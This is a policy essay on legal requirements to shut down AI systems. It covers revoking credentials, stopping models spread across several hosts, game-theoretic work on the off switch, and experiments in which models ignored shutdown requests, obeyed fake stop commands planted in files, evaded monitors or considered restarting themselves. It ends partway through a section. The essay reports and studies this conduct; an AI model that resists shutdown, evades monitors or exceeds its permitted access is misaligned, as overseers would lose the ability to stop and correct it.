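Engineers have made progress on invalidating agents' credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a legal and technical design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those an agent has passed to its helpers. The chip maker Nvidia has software that issues new credentials whenever an agent's isolated workspace restarts, so the old ones stop working. Nvidia also states that its Sentry system, which monitors agents from outside the machine they run on, can take milliseconds to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary.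 That speed helps contain an agent, but quarantine doesn't reverse anything the agent did before it reached the boundary.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that revoking an agent's access is harder than closing a resigning employee's account. An employee usually has a known leaving date, but an agent may have to be cut off because its task has ended, its underlying model has changed, a credential has leaked, or an attacker has planted false information in its memory. The paper therefore recommends a "suspended" state between active and retired, which lets an operator pause an agent without destroying the records of what it did.

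Methods for stopping agents that run for weeks and delegate work are still at the research stage. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) cites several papers from July and August 2026 on limiting or withdrawing agents' authority, including one by Sajjad Khan on the gap between the stop commands in agent software and what those commands enforce. A law requiring every agent to be fully stoppable today would depend on methods that engineers are still developing.

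### One sentence of law in five situations

The duty to be "able to shut the system down promptly" has the same wording for every developer, but what a developer must do to meet it depends on where the model runs and who holds the weights.

| Situation | What the developer would have to do | Can it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A model served only from the developer's own interface | Close the interface and stop its own servers | Yes, within minutes if it has practised |
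| A model hosted by several cloud companies | Get every host to withdraw the model | Yes, if it has arranged this in advance |
| Agents that have acted on outside systems | Stop the agents and ask outsiders to halt or reverse the rest | Partly |
| A training run or an internal model | Halt the run, end staff access and lock up saved copies | Yes, if someone notices and decides to |
| Weights that anyone can download | Reach every copy on other people's machines | No |

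A developer that offers a model only through its own interface can block every request at one gateway and then stop the servers behind it.

A developer whose model runs on several hosts has to rely on other companies to stop it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available on its release day through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon's cloud (AWS), Microsoft Foundry and others. Three days later, according to the news site The State of AI, AWS revoked the model for all users of its Bedrock service at Anthropic's request. Microsoft's services stopped offering it too. Both hosts cooperated on a Friday evening, while the US government was watching. A smaller host in another time zone might have taken until Monday, so a developer needs either remote control over each host's copies or a contract that sets a deadline.

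Hosts can also restore a model at different times. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) scheduled the company's own services to resume on 1 July and promised to re-enable the model on the three big clouds "as quickly as possible". A late restart is an inconvenience, but the same lack of coordination during a shutdown would leave a dangerous model available on one cloud after the others had removed it.

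Once agents have acted on outside systems, the owners of those systems may be better placed than the developer to stop them. Hugging Face ended the July intrusion with its own security team and agents before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so a shutdown duty on the developer would not have helped at that point. This is the strongest technical argument for also giving ordinary organisations the means to detect and stop agents in their own networks, as the Stop Rogue AI Act proposes.

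Developers can easily stop a training run and resume it later because they save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, at intervals. They lose only the work since the latest checkpoint and the time it takes to investigate. Stopping an internal model doesn't cut off any customers, but problems with it are harder to notice because there are no outside users to complain. Staff may also have given an internal agent access to the company's own computers, so the shutdown control should run on separate machines that the agent can't reach.

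### Copies of the weights

Publishing a model's weights severely limits what any shutdown requirement can achieve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computing), but running the finished model takes only a few. An inspector could therefore find the building that trained the model much more easily than every one of the thousands of small machines that might be running it.

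Deleting a model can be difficult even if the developer never releases it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, says that ordinary training creates many copies across many chips, as well as checkpoints. Someone might also extract the weights through the physical signals a chip gives off. A developer can delete every copy it knows about and still be unable to prove to a suspicious government that none is left. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

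If a developer shares weights with a small group, authorities may still be able to prevent further spread, though they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. After a public release, they have almost no chance of containing the weights, and a shutdown requirement can't change that. A government that wants control over an open-weight model therefore has to decide before publication whether it is safe to release.

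Stopping one model may also achieve little if others can do the same thing. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with public weights. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, but if it is right, the shutdown cut off millions of users without removing the capability that worried the government.

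### When stopping does harm

Engineers who build industrial machines have long had to decide how fast an emergency stop should be. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, and cuts it once the machine is still.
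- A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on afterwards.

The emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and a risk assessment determines which. A heavy saw blade may coast for a long time if it loses power, so using the motor to brake it can be safer than cutting the power immediately.

An AI service has rough equivalents of these stop categories. Cutting off the servers mid-task is like a category 0 stop. For a controlled stop, the operator would refuse new tasks, bring existing ones to a safe point, hand them over to people or other software, and then end inference. Pausing the agents while the model stays loaded is like a category 2 stop. The June shutdown was abrupt. The State of AI reports that running sessions failed with errors.

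Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records from one database to another. An abrupt stop could leave some records in both databases and some in neither, while a controlled stop would let the current batch finish. Ordinary software should carry out the controlled stop, not the agent itself, because the stop is only as reliable as whatever performs it. A controlled stop is usually better when the agent is faulty, but it gives a hostile agent more time to do harm, so a hostile agent should usually be stopped immediately. Operators may have to choose before they know which kind of agent they have.

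#### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a model abruptly does more harm when people rely on it. A hospital that used a frontier model to summarise patients' notes could go back to reading them if it still had enough staff on duty. A grid operator that used one to forecast electricity demand would need another forecast within hours. Both could be in trouble if the model stopped without warning, but rehearsing a shutdown would prevent most of the harm.

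The effect on customers depends on how the service handles requests for the stopped model. AI Central describes errors that directed users to Opus 4.8, while The State of AI says new requests went to a weaker model. Both may be true of different products. If the service sends requests to another model, the customer's software keeps working, perhaps with worse results. If it returns an error, the software fails until somebody changes a setting, which may take a while outside working hours.

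In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, security executives recommend that customers prepare by listing where they use AI models, finding a fallback for their most important processes and avoiding dependence on a single provider. One of them, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, says smaller companies are more likely to depend on one model. The fallback also has to use a different model, because a hospital that bought Fable 5 through both AWS and Microsoft would have lost access through both on the same evening.

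When a model is shut down, other models may not have enough capacity to serve all its users. For example, if one model handled 40 of every 100 requests and its competitors handled the other 60 at 80 per cent of their capacity, the competitors could absorb only 15 more, leaving 25 unserved. Someone would have to decide who gets the spare capacity, and it would be better to decide well before an emergency that a hospital has priority over a holiday-booking chatbot.

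Most customers are not ready to stop agents either. ITPro reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. The company sells data security products and so benefits from alarming results, but customers see the problem too. Some now demand stop powers in their contracts with AI vendors, according to Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith who spoke to TechTarget for *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She says customers can't just shut the systems down themselves, because the systems no longer run on their premises.

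#### Slowing down before stopping

Graduated measures reduce this harm by removing the dangerous part of a service first. A developer could stop accepting new users, limit the number of requests, or disable agents' access to outside tools while the model kept answering questions. If the danger persisted, the developer could move essential services to a backup and then stop inference altogether. Many dependent services would lose some quality but keep running.

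Such measures take time to build. Anthropic eventually dealt with the June problem by training a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The controls ended eighteen days after the order.

Restarting a model needs as much care as stopping it. Under the machinery standard, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine; restarting requires a separate command. An AI service needs a similar safeguard, or tasks waiting when the model stopped could all run at once when it restarts. Lawmakers have mostly neglected this. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate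 a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

### Stopping AI on a larger scale

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technical readiness of dozens of measures governments could use to halt dangerous AI work across many companies and countries. A high grade means that no technological hurdle remains, and a low one that not even a working prototype exists.

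| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Restrict computing at the data centre, for example with chip kill switches | High |
| Move AI chips into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Protect model weights against theft | Medium |
| Use hardware features in chips to report their location | Low |
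| Monitor or restrict ordinary consumer computers | Low |

The grades are preliminary estimates and cover only technology. Inspecting data centres may need no new inventions, but foreign governments would have to let the inspectors in. More recent work is similarly cautious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes control through chips as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check that countries are respecting a halt on research, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and warns that some aren't ready for use.

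A halt becomes harder the longer it is delayed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10,000 GPUs to train today would take about 120 in four years, if the training time stayed the same. At the faster rate, it would take about 170 after one year and about three after two. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how long inspecting large data centres would be enough to enforce a halt.

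#### If a system has already spread

Barnett and colleagues conclude that a dangerous system still confined to data centres would be relatively easy to shut down, since authorities could find the buildings and turn them off. They are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread to personal computers.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer examined three drastic options for that situation. He considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach.

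Detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground would create electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. One estimate is that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding would cut it tenfold. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

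Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. Twelve organisations, nine headquartered in the United States, run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would still work for about a day from stored copies, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

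The remaining option Vermeer considers is to release specialised software that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. He thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, but it is highly speculative, and the software might itself escape control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable once a system has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and planning with other countries much more important. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he considers better whenever the target is known.

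Officials might not know what to shut down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If an AI was responsible, participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. That judgement reflects how the organisers wrote the scenario as much as the state of the technology, but it is plausible that officials would have to identify the attacker before they could agree on what to turn off.

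In a newer framework, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to match the response to the type of failure. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. These could be in place now with fairly little political difficulty. For a system that deliberately undermines human control, he recommends planned escalation, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. Cutting power could endanger people on life support, so he also wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and electricity supplies beforehand. Otherwise officials might hesitate to order a shutdown even when they needed one.

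Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from eliminating it, and warns against lifting emergency measures before the system is eliminated. A contained system might have left dormant copies on scattered devices that could start running again once the power and the network came back.

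## Does a shutdown requirement still work if the AI resists?

In the lecture slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell separates the ordinary engineering challenges of turning off an AI agent, such as the expense, from the extraordinary challenge that the agent may act to prevent the shutdown. A law that requires an off switch deals with the ordinary challenges, but whether it deals with the extraordinary one depends on how the model behaves and how much the shutdown relies on the model's cooperation.

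### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that this could be difficult, because a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes both, along with co-author Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

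Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 90 to 100 per cent, so a program that picks the action most likely to achieve its goal will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. The result is the same for almost any other errand.

The argument applies to systems that plan towards a goal and can affect their own off switch, so it has little bearing on a chatbot answering one question. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Self-preservation would help the agent fetch the coffee but conflict with respecting people's wishes. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing how much weight it gives each goal.

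### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and Russell's group turned this informal argument into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much the human would value the result. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

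| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Propose the action and accept a veto | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth more because an informed human allows the good action and vetoes the bad one. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, which is the expected loss that the veto prevents (0.2 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks both a good and a bad result are possible.

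The veto is valuable because it gives the robot information about the action. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the robot off, waiting would have an expected value of 2, compared with 4 for acting at once.

#### When the assumptions fail

The result assumes that the robot is unsure what the human wants and that the human judges well. Suppose the human makes the wrong call a fraction m of the time, whether the robot's proposed action is good or bad. Waiting for the human's decision is then worth 8 − 12m, compared with 4 for acting alone, so waiting is better only if m is below one third.

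If the robot becomes more confident and puts the chance of a bad result at 1 per cent, acting alone is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1m, where m is the human's error rate. Waiting is then worse than acting alone if the human errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. This is a weakness because the veto matters most when the robot is wrongly confident, and the more confident the robot is, the less reason it has to wait.

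A robot would sometimes be right to ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

To model a human who makes mistakes, *The Off-Switch Game* uses convenient mathematical forms for those mistakes and for the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these forms typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes a different simplification by letting the human and the AI have different information. That fits frontier models better, since an agent that has read ten thousand files knows things its overseer doesn't.

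The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human, which lawmakers can't take for granted. If training has taught a model to aim at something else, such as a high score on its tasks, its reasoning about shutdown will be more like the coffee robot's.

### The shutdown problem in decision theory

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proves that these requirements are hard to combine. In Thorstad's account, the proof assumes that the agent has consistent preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), plans ahead, and cares about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

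Such an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers the future it expects without a shutdown, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the one it expects with a shutdown. It will leave the button alone only if it is indifferent between the two, and a competent agent with ordinary goals will seldom be exactly indifferent.

Thorstad objects that the proof leaves out the human's request. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An emphatic request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares what people want will also mind disobeying them. On his view, the proof supports fears of catastrophe only if the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete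 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a somewhat similar approach, putting the shutdown button inside a game in which the AI's payoff is the human's preferences.

Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals a system might learn lead it to avoid shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's result assumes that every set of goals consistent with the training is equally likely. Thorstad replies that trained models generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that an earlier theorem, which describes what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values, reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

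#### A proposed solution and its price

Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths. Such an agent still prefers a better ten-minute run to a worse one, but it has no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one, so it has nothing to gain by delaying its own shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained small agents this way in simple grid games, where they collect coins and can press a button that changes the game's length. The agents learned to choose among the possible lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within whichever length they got.

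Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 10. An ordinary agent takes the long game, while an agent that picks each length half the time averages 5.5 coins. A customer who wants an agent to finish a month-long project will not want one that is indifferent between stopping after a day and continuing. The loss may be acceptable for some systems, but no developer would want to accept it while its competitors didn't.

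### What the experiments found

In 2025 Palisade Research, a US group, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, each model saw a message warning that fetching the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

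Resistance rates varied greatly with the instructions. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and telling it that this instruction outranked all others lowered the rate to 2 per cent. Palisade also found more resistance when models were told they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*.

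#### Were the instructions ambiguous?

One criticism is that the models had two conflicting instructions and no way to tell which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this in a similar set-up, with 1,000 runs of the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition.

| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
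| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Compliance comes before everything else, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent can't be compared with Palisade's figures because even a model that looked around briefly before complying counted as a failure. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs in each condition. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when Google DeepMind tried it in the same environment.

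Google DeepMind concludes that the original resistance to shutdown came from confusion over priorities and provides little evidence of a survival drive. A commenter on the write-up disagreed, arguing that the model may well work out that avoiding shutdown helps with its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction. In his view, developers would then have to write such an instruction for every unwanted shortcut, and longer training on long tasks could strengthen this reasoning. Someone replying in the thread accepted that the model might reason this way about its current task, but saw no sign of a general drive to keep running.

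The dispute over whether an AI resists shutdown out of confusion or because of a drive to avoid it matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because either way the AI keeps working after someone has told it to stop. The cause does affect the remedy, since better instructions can fix confusion but might only hide a drive.

#### Tests on the models of 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much wider range of tasks. They inserted a shutdown request at ten points in records of software agents at work and noted the model's reply. The request came in six forms, from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the team had cancelled the task. Each agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. Using 50 tasks from each of three collections, they ran 63,000 trials.

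The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on the first collection, 3.6 per cent on the second (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent on the third (real developers' sessions). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three. The table gives results for the second collection. Its last column shows how often each model stopped because of a fake request that the researchers had planted in a file or query result.

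| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
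| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last two columns show why "obey every stop command" would be a bad rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for a genuine request, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, so anyone who could add a line of text to its files could halt it. Fable 5 was hard to fool, but without a signature check it also ignored many genuine requests. Adding the check removed most of the trade-off between obeying genuine requests and rejecting fakes. The figures without the check come from 300 trials per model, compared with 3,000 with it, and the test of fake requests was smaller still.

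In the real developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures to comply, or fewer than 200 of 21,000 trials, came after the agent had checked the signature and confirmed that the order was genuine. Some agents wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. The wording of the request also affected compliance. On the command-line tasks without a signature check, models failed to comply with 31.1 per cent of requests that cited a nearly exhausted budget, but only 3.1 per cent of those that cited a human overseer. Kimi K3 responded to one budget warning by resolving to finish quickly.

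If 0.3 per cent of agents kept working after the first shutdown request, a developer that had to stop 100,000 at once would still have about 300 running.

These tests leave out some of the most important behaviour. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. They also tested only goals they had given the agents, not goals that training might have instilled by accident.

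#### How strong is the evidence?

Other experiments have produced more dramatic numbers. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model first plays a system facing replacement and then plays the candidate to replace it. Across 1,000 scenarios, most instruction-trained models favoured whichever role they were playing more than 40 per cent of the time. The test measures the advice models give, though, not whether they would stop anyone from switching them off. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper from two University of California campuses in which all seven models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown.

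Anthropic advises caution about rates from its own tests of this sort, because its researchers were deliberately searching for failures, and a lower rate for one model may mean only that they hadn't found the right scenario. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies with such problems in mind. It rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is, and it finds no study whose results would clearly carry over to real use. The review covers models only up to mid-2025 and adds that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically.

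Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor on 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and the older model received 73. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for the older model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of its own samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

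The same system card includes a result from the UK's AI Security Institute that resembles the shutdown experiments but concerns staying within permitted limits. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the rate fell about thirtyfold, to 2 of 500 runs.

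Real cases are rarer and milder than those in experiments. According to the Chinese news report *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026), an internal OpenAI model learned it would be shut down and considered arranging its own restart, but then dropped the idea.

### Developers still control the hardware

There is a good case that none of this matters much yet. The models in these experiments were responding to messages, and none was shown keeping control of a data centre while its owner tried to cut the power. A developer doesn't need a model's agreement to turn off its servers. OpenAI says that its internal monitoring of Astra pages people who can stop Astra's work, and that it paused any workloads that did not meet its new safeguards until they did.

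This view is mostly right for a model that runs only on its developer's machines, and it supports keeping the basic shutdown requirement simple. It is weaker when a customer's agent runs on someone else's servers, because the customer may have little control beyond telling the agent to stop and closing its accounts. Cutting the power also does nothing about tasks the agent has passed to other systems or weights someone has copied elsewhere.

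Control of the hardware also helps only if somebody decides to shut the system down. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals misconduct less reliably than earlier models' did, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to try. The company hasn't seen it do this in a serious way without being told to. But a system that could reliably hide its behaviour would not need to interfere with the shutdown mechanism, because nobody would know there was a reason to use it.

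### From a working switch to tested behaviour

Lawmakers can deal with much of the problem by adding a few words to the broad principle, so that it requires the developer to be able to stop the system *without relying on the model's cooperation*. A developer whose only shutdown mechanism was a message asking its agents to stop would then be in breach, even if the agents had complied in every drill.

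The added words don't cover agents in other people's hands, where the model's own response may be the first safeguard, so the law may also need a duty about how the model behaves. The obvious principle, "a model must not resist shutdown", is hard to apply. An agent that finishes saving a file before it stops might count as resisting. So might one that ignores an unsigned command, although that is often the right thing to do. Researchers run into the same difficulty. In the developer sessions, nearly a fifth of the failures Biyani and colleagues analysed were replies that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

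The same duty is much easier to state as a test. An agency could specify signed and fake shutdown requests, the types of task, the wordings and when to interrupt, then set a maximum failure rate for each. The wording can't be left to the developer, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7 or 100 per cent depending on the instructions. The number of trials also matters. If a model passes 1,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, a little over three times the number each model underwent in *ShutdownMod*.

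A fixed test will quickly become less reliable, because its scenarios can leak into training data and a model could learn to stop only in those scenarios. Drawing new scenarios from recent real work would help. Two AI judges were about as likely to mistake tests built from developers' sessions for real use as they were to recognise genuine transcripts as real, but they easily identified tests built from standard benchmarks. An agency could therefore keep the same method and pass mark but use new scenarios in each round.

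Current proposals mostly leave out the possibility that an AI will resist shutdown. H.R. 9917 treats sabotage of a shutdown as a trigger for an emergency order but does not require testing whether a model is prone to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators prioritize testing what models do over questions about what models know about themselves.

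Failing a shutdown test need not keep a model off the market. A model that ignores 5 per cent of genuine stop requests might be acceptable as a chatbot on its developer's servers, where an engineer can end the session. It would be a poor choice for an agent that moves money or runs inside a hospital's network, and a regulator could reasonably bar it from those uses until it passes.

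## How can a broad safety duty be enforced?

A shutdown test changes little unless someone runs it and the developer faces consequences for failing. A broad duty also requires someone to decide what counts as failing. American law currently leaves that decision to the companies, the auditors they hire, or courts and agencies that act after harm has happened. Senators have also discussed a "duty of care" whose meaning officials and companies would have to work out over time.

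### Holding companies to their own rules

Under California's SB 53, most of which took effect in January 2026, every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. This requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists ten matters the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the protection of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

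The law leaves companies to set the thresholds and choose the safeguards, but the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a company fails to comply with its own framework. A specific promise therefore becomes a detailed rule that binds only the company that made it. If a developer promises to stop a misbehaving model within fifteen minutes and takes forty, the state can sue. If it promises to "respond appropriately", the state has very little to sue over, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

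New York and Illinois have since adopted much the same design. The table draws on New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
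| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and ask for more information than the statute lists. For example, the office could require every developer to publish how long its last shutdown took, but the statute gives it no clear power to rule that the time was too long.

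A state can enforce a company's framework only if it learns of violations, and employees are likely to know about them first. California and Illinois protect employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report dangers or violations, and both require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Lawmakers removed contractors from California's protections before SB 53 passed, according to a California Legislature analysis. The expert report that Governor Newsom released in November recommends covering contractors and former employees. The RAISE Act itself has no whistleblower section.

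#### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can also change its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, rivals with weaker safeguards would set the pace. The change was one reason the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). OpenAI had made a similar change in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

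According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. The paper gives no details of this, and ARI campaigns for stricter law. The paper also mentions allegations that developers have reinterpreted their own requirements. This is harder to police than an open change because the wording stays the same, and the state would have to persuade a judge that the company had misread its own document.

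SB 53 does little to stop a developer from weakening its safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification, so it would be enough to say that competitors won't stop either. The law still has some value because journalists, investors and employees can see which commitments the company has dropped, and a company may hesitate to weaken a promise in public.

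The companies' reasons have some merit, because the public gains little if one developer's pause only sends its customers to another. But this supports applying the same minimum to every developer, so that none loses its market position by keeping its word. Lawmakers could partly achieve this without designing any safeguards. They could require every framework to include a shutdown time and a date for the next drill, and bar companies from lengthening the shutdown time until a regulator has seen their evidence for doing so.

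### Outside verifiers

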